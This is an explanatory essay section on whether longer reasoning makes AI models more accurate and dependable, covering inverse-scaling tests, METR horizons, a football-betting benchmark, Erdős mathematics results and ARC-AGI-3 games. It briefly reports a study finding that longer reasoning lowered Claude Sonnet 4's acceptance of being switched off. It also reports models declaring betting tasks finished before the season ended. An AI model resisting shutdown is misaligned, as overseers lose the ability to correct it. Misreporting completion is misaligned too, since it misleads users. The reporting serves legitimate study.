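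*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that, for many questions, a short plausible argument may exist for only one or two of the options, while a long one can justify almost any of them. Answers from long runs would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them. The existing data can't rule this out. This matters less to users, who get inconsistent answers either way, but it means that comparing long and short runs can't show that longer thinking causes the inconsistency. The experiment with budgets tests this better because the researchers chose the length, and it found that longer thinking made answers slightly more consistent.

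### When more thinking lowers accuracy

Some of the same researchers had earlier looked for tasks on which models get worse as they think for longer, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. It compared different lengths of reasoning either by asking for a particular reasoning budget or by taking five answers to the same question and ranking them by length. Only the first method controls how much the model thinks, though the requested budgets changed the actual length only modestly.

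The simplest task is to count two fruits, an apple and an orange, when the prompt also contains irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. With irrelevant Python code in place of the probabilities, it fell to about 80%. The researchers set the reasoning budget in these tests, so the drops are good evidence that the extra thinking did harm. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell further, from 70% to 30% with five distracting statements, but only when the researchers ranked its answers by length. Its long answers may have been the ones where it had already gone wrong.

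Familiar wording could mislead the models too. In one question, they were told that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and asked how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but the models often recognised the birthday paradox and started on the usual mathematics. OpenAI's o3 did better when the prompt contained more distractions, apparently because the paradox was then harder to recognise. This fits Kambhampati's idea of approximate retrieval rather well.

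In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Showing the model a few examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this. On logic puzzles in which the model must work out who lives where from a list of clues, the longest of the five answers were less accurate than the shortest. But when the researchers set the reasoning budget, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and rose again, and o3 improved on the largest puzzles.

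Longer reasoning also lowered the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off, from 60% to 47%, while o3's share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. Answers to most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to find failures, and they saw no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, including one whose questions contained irrelevant information. Their results therefore show that more thinking can reduce accuracy, not that it usually does. The results also don't show whether longer thinking makes runs agree more often, since a model can become less accurate but more consistent if it starts making the same mistake every time.

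All nine models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the flagship models of late 2026. The test would be easy to repeat, because the code is public and the counting questions are easy to generate. Training can also change the pattern, at least in audio models. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that longer reasoning made an untrained audio model much worse and brought no clear benefit after ordinary reinforcement learning. When the training also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. A version that penalised overthinking reached 77.1% with 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, so the paper offers little evidence about chains thousands of tokens long.

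### Half the time and four times in five

Headlines about models completing long tasks usually give METR's 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR also estimates an 80% horizon, which is much shorter.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | At least 5.2 |

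The 80% horizon for Mythos Preview is nearly seven times that for Opus 4.5, so reliability on long tasks has improved a great deal. It is less clear whether the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has narrowed. The Opus figures come from METR's original set of tasks, and METR gives only a lower bound for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon because it can't reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks.

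Accumulating mistakes would produce some gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. If a model had the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, its success rate would fall exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times its 80% horizon (ln 0.5/ln 0.8). Both models have a wider gap than that. A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for a model.

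A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length might solve every task on half its attempts, or it might always solve half the tasks and never solve the others. Only the first model is inconsistent in the sense that Hägele and colleagues measured. The gap between the horizons doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it is evidence that models are unreliable on long tasks, but not that repeated runs on the same task give different results.

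### A season of football bets

Long tasks also test whether a model sticks to its own plan. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) gave models a simulated bankroll and had them bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season, one matchday at a time. The models had decades of past results, detailed player statistics and the bookmakers' odds. They could write and run their own prediction software, and typically made 500 to 1,000 tool calls per season. Grady and colleagues ran five models five times each at maximum reasoning.

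| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Every model lost money on average, and only three of the 25 runs made a profit. All the runs used the same matches and odds, so the wide range of returns for a single model comes from differences in its bets, though small differences in bets can produce large differences in returns.

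The models could have avoided serious losses without beating the bookmakers, whose odds included a margin of about 5%. The rules required one bet per matchday and allowed bets of a penny. A model that bet a penny on each of the 120 matchdays could have lost at most £1.20 of its £220 starting money, or about 0.5%, which is better than any model's average. One run of GPT-5.4 switched to penny bets after it worked out that it had no advantage over the market.

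More often, the models failed to act on what they had worked out. The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much to stake:

$$f^*=\frac{rp-(1-p)}{r}$$

Here f* is the fraction of the bankroll to bet, p is the probability of winning, and r is the profit per pound staked if the bet wins. With a 50% chance of winning £1.20 per pound, the formula recommends staking about 8% of the bankroll. Kimi K2.5 correctly wrote a cautious version that stakes a quarter of what the formula recommends, so it could never recommend more than 25% of the bankroll, but the model never managed to use the function. That run ended when it accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a single match, Burnley against Luton. In seven of the 25 runs, the model wrote code for Kelly staking but didn't use it when placing bets.

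In one run, GLM-5 wrote three reviews of its own performance. Each correctly attributed its losses to using a fixed estimate of how often matches end in a draw and to overrating home teams, but GLM-5 fixed neither problem. In eight runs, a model declared the task finished before the season ended. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote six separate final summaries as its money ran down.

Lack of knowledge also contributed. Grady and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to predictions that were worse than those implied by the odds. They also graded the strategies with a marking scheme built in consultation with betting experts, and the best model earned 26.5% of the available marks. When three runs of Claude Opus 4.6 received the marking scheme in advance, their strategies scored 55% and their average loss shrank to 0.7%. A person with two years' experience of football modelling made a profit of 5.1%,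 and an AI researcher new to betting lost 4.3%. Both beat the average of every model that lacked the marking scheme, but each is a single result from one season, and the first person's own football model gave a 38% chance of a loss. A standard statistical method from the 1990s lost 15.4%, which beat three of the five language models.

KellyBench shows that early-2026 models at their highest reasoning settings could write down a sound plan and then not follow it for a whole season. Grady and colleagues didn't run the same models with less thinking, so their results can't show whether reasoning helped or hurt. The flagship models of late 2026 may well follow their plans better.

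### Being right more often and being dependable

Suppose two models each complete 90% of their tasks. Model A has a 90% chance of succeeding on any task, while model B always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the other 10%. A benchmark that runs each task once would score them about equally, but they need different supervision. A user can learn which tasks model B fails and trust it with the rest. Model A could fail on any task, so the user has to check all its work, and its chance of completing ten tasks in a row is only about 35%.

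Repeating a task helps A but not B. If A's runs are independent and their answers can be compared, taking the majority of three raises its success rate from 90% to 97%. This is practical for a mathematics problem with a short answer, but much harder for work that changes something in the world, because a model can't undo a bet or a file deletion after comparing runs. On such work, a model has to identify its own mistakes during the run, and in KellyBench the models often did so but carried on anyway.

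Longer thinking has clearly made models right more often, and evidence from 2025 suggests that larger thinking budgets also make their answers slightly more consistent. An average score is still not enough for a user who needs dependable work. Repeated runs of the same task show whether a model's successes are stable, and an 80% or 95% success threshold is a better guide than a 50% one to what the model can do unsupervised.

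## What do new puzzles and unsolved mathematics show?

A model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found, or the rules of a game it has never seen. Success on unsolved mathematics and unfamiliar games is therefore the strongest evidence that gains extend beyond the training data, although it rarely shows how much reasoning contributed.

### Secret problems with known answers

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, contains several hundred unpublished mathematics problems. Its first three tiers range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is at research level. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI reports a score of 98%.

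Epoch AI corrected the set after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. But the correction explains little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% on the whole set would be only about 9% on the problems without errors.

A more serious reason for doubt is that OpenAI funded the creation of Tiers 1 to 4, as Epoch AI discloses. That doesn't show that OpenAI trained Astra on the problems, but it may have had access to them even though the public didn't. The comparison is also between an old model and a new one, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Astra led on mathematics benchmarks in September but not on software engineering, so whatever improved its mathematics didn't put it ahead everywhere.

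### The unit distance problem

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a rescaled grid does slightly better, giving

$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

pairs for some constant C. Since log log n keeps growing, the exponent drifts back towards 1 as n increases. Erdős conjectured that the same is true of every arrangement, and most mathematicians agreed with him for nearly 80 years.

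In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. It proved that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, for some fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton later showed that δ can be 0.014. With that value, the guaranteed number of unit distances exceeds the 2n of an ordinary grid only beyond about 3 × 10²¹ points, so a computer search through arrangements would have been very unlikely to show that the conjecture was false.

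Erdős's grid can be described using the Gaussian integers, which are numbers a + bi where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose extra symmetries create more unit distances. It proved that suitable systems exist using theorems that number theorists knew well but hadn't expected to matter for distances in the plane. A group of outside mathematicians checked the proof. One of them, Thomas Bloom, asked whether it had taught people something new about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes".

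OpenAI says it used a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. If so, this result owes more to the model's own reasoning, and less to special tools or targeted training, than most results do. But outsiders don't know how large the model is or what data OpenAI trained it on, and they can't test its base model for comparison.

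The model produced this proof while OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems, and OpenAI didn't say in the announcement how many of the others the model failed to solve. OpenAI later measured how often its models solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing power. But it chose that problem because a model had already solved it, so the results can't show how a model would do on the next unsolved problem.

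### What an open problem rules out

A problem listed as "open" may already have been solved. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers said GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

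If a problem really is open, the model can't recite a complete solution, but it can still combine published ideas. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an early version of Astra. The company said that nobody had made progress on the main result for any of these problems in at least a decade. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without citing them properly. The model still solved the problems, but it started closer to the solutions than the announcement suggested.

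Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, warn that even a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to a known method. Experts can take a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. Mathematicians also combine known methods, so a model should not be criticised for doing the same. A combination is stronger evidence of generalisation when the ideas were further apart. The unit distance proof joined two fields that specialists had not connected in this way. Someone could still call that retrieval, as in the dispute over what chains of thought mean, but retrieval that can connect distant fields is much less limited than the word suggests.

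### Sixty-eight problems and a fixed budget

Announced solutions don't show how often a model succeeds, since ten of them could come from ten attempts or from 1,000. The mathematician Terence Tao made this complaint in a 2026 lecture, which Adamczewski and Bloom quote: "Successes are announced and failures are not." When OpenAI published its ten August results, Willison (2026) noted that the company had given a cost of under $2,000 for each solution but had not said how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

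First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, avoids this problem by fixing its questions in advance. For its second round, in June 2026, it used ten research problems that the contributors had solved but never published. Seven of the ten received a passing answer from at least one of four AI systems, so any single system may have solved far fewer. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the models also produced "copious amounts of garbage", which people had to sort from the good answers.

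For a harder test, Bloom chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a $300 budget, a 72-hour limit, no internet access and no human help. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

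Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets or a different set-up. The table includes the original run.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra failed in all 172 of its attempts on 56 other conjectures, so its average success rate on those is probably below 2%. An overall score of 3% doesn't show that Astra solves a few problems every time and many others practically never.

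The repeated attempts also show that Astra's lead wasn't luck. Solving two of 68 problems when the other four models solved none could easily be chance, but Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all eight further attempts, each time for under $300, while the other models failed at both. The repeats also make recall unlikely, because Adamczewski and Bloom think, on a first look, that the six solutions to problem 74 use three different arguments.

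Problem 1, which dates from 1931, gives an idea of the difficulty. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two work, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}, but {3, 5, 6, 7} also works and has a smaller maximum. Erdős believed that the largest of n such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fixed positive fraction, there is a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

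*OpenAI Model's Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers as saying that the most notable results from language models have tended to be examples or counterexamples. That would suggest the models have a narrower ability than mathematics in general requires. But the pattern has exceptions, since three of Astra's five solutions are proofs.

All five models had the same tools, including a computer algebra system, helper agents and an offline library of 476,000 papers. An earlier test on other open conjectures found that the helpers and the library made no difference to accuracy. Tools therefore don't explain why Astra beat the other models, but its lead could come from better reasoning, a larger model or more practice at writing Lean. Developers have good reason to provide that practice, because a Lean checker is an almost ideal verifier for reinforcement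 learning. It accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so flawed reasoning gets no reward even when the conclusion is correct.

The Lean requirement probably makes the scores understate mathematical ability. The unit distance proof takes 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing, but the later Lean version has 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of those lines were needed for a known theorem that Lean's library didn't yet include.

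### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An independent advisory group of mathematicians helped OpenAI plan the release but has not endorsed the findings.

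Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version by late November. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that, within a day of publication, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Checking a difficult proof can take months, so the small number of withdrawals, three out of 722, is only limited reassurance. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Another mathematician, Roland Bauerschmidt, called some of the texts AI slop.

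Bloom's list is a useful check on OpenAI's selection because he fixed it before the release. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release. Two months earlier, nobody had solved any. Astra's 3% therefore measured one model on one budget, and later results had already exceeded it. It isn't clear how much of the later progress came from a better model and how much from more computing power per problem.

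The model's success rate can't be found by dividing 372 groups by 4,000 problems, which gives about 9%, because a group can cover several problems and OpenAI may have left out solutions it considered minor. The choice of problems matters even more. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions were so specific that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had generated them. If so, the set may be skewed towards problems it can solve. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve, which would let others see how they differ from the ones it solved.

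OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If this account is right, the results came mostly from the model rather than the software around it. Sutherland recommends treating such claims as unverified until others can run the model, and OpenAI hasn't published its prompts.

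In September, OpenAI announced a Lean-certified proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes predict infinite speeds. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the effort involved a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars in computing. Two mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas. The company denies this, and Lean can't settle the dispute because it checks whether a proof is correct, not who or what supplied the ideas.

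### Right answers from the wrong rule

Puzzles test generalisation differently because they need little specialist knowledge, but each one has new rules. Each puzzle in ConceptARC, a collection of visual puzzles, shows a few grids before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid.

In 2025, Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute compared the models' correct answers with the rules the models gave for them. Quanta Magazine reports that some of these rules relied on what the group called "surface-level 'shortcuts'". Suppose the intended rule is to remove the smallest shape, and in every example the smallest shape is also the leftmost. A model that removes the leftmost shape may get full marks but then fail on a grid where the smallest shape is in the middle.

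The study shows why accuracy alone can overstate what a model has understood. But it relies on the models' own explanations, which don't always match the process behind their answers. A model might describe a shortcut after using a better rule, or the other way round. A firmer test is to change the puzzle so that the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers.

### Games without instructions

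ARC-AGI-3, released by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, comes close to doing that. Each of its 135 environments is a turn-based game with several levels and no instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Later levels can add new mechanics, so a player who wins the first level with a wrong theory is likely to get stuck. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for skill at puzzles, and at least two of them solved each environment. The benchmark also counts actions, so a model that tries everything until something works scores poorly.

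At first, every frontier model that the ARC Prize Foundation tested scored below 1%. The foundation then studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that both models often identified what a single action did but failed to infer how the game worked as a whole. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth step that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container first.

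The models also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 took a game about combinations of keys for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, and wasted its moves on that theory. Opus 4.7 won the first level of another game in 37 actions by acting on the wrong theory that clicking would teleport its character. The game actually required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the first level was simple enough for the wrong theory to work. The model treated the win as confirmation and never recovered on the second level. This resembles the ConceptARC shortcuts, except that here the second level exposed the mistake.

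### What changed by September

GPT-6 Astra was far better at the same kind of game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores on a set of unpublished games, using two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

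| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness accounts for the difference between the columns, but not for most of the progress since earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, not the 99.9% that many reports used. Better memory had also helped Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain to keeping the model's reasoning and compressing long conversations.

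On the standard harness, the score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, although the model did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. With the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference. Reasoning may still have mattered, because a game gives the model many turns in which to act, see what happens and adjust, so it can work through a problem step by step without writing a long chain of thought before each move. Training for reasoning may also have improved how the model plays at every effort setting. The table shows that long deliberation wasn't necessary once the model could keep track of its earlier work, but it doesn't show how much the training contributed.

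Astra's notes give some idea of what it did differently. It recorded the state of the game and its plans in a compact code of its own, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes. Other models had kept similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise. According to the theory of chain of thought, explicit records like these should help with a long sequential task. In a separate set-up where it could run code, Astra also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened in the game. Opus 4.7 had not made that kind of check when it won with a wrong theory.

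With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It would be unlikely to do this by blind trial and error, or by mostly matching new games to old ones. The result is much better evidence of generalisation than a high score on a familiar exam.

Astra may have practised on games like these before the test. ARC Prize withholds the test games but lets anyone play a public set, so a developer could build thousands of similar games and train a model on them. Games suit reinforcement learning because a program can easily check whether the model has won. A model trained this way would still have to work out each new game, but it would already have learned to try the controls, look for a goal and check its first theory. That skill would be useful, though less general than the ability to handle any unfamiliar situation. Outsiders can't tell how much such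 practice Astra had, or how much of its improvement came from a larger model or better data. ARC Prize regards the result as meaningful progress towards generalisation, but notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations.
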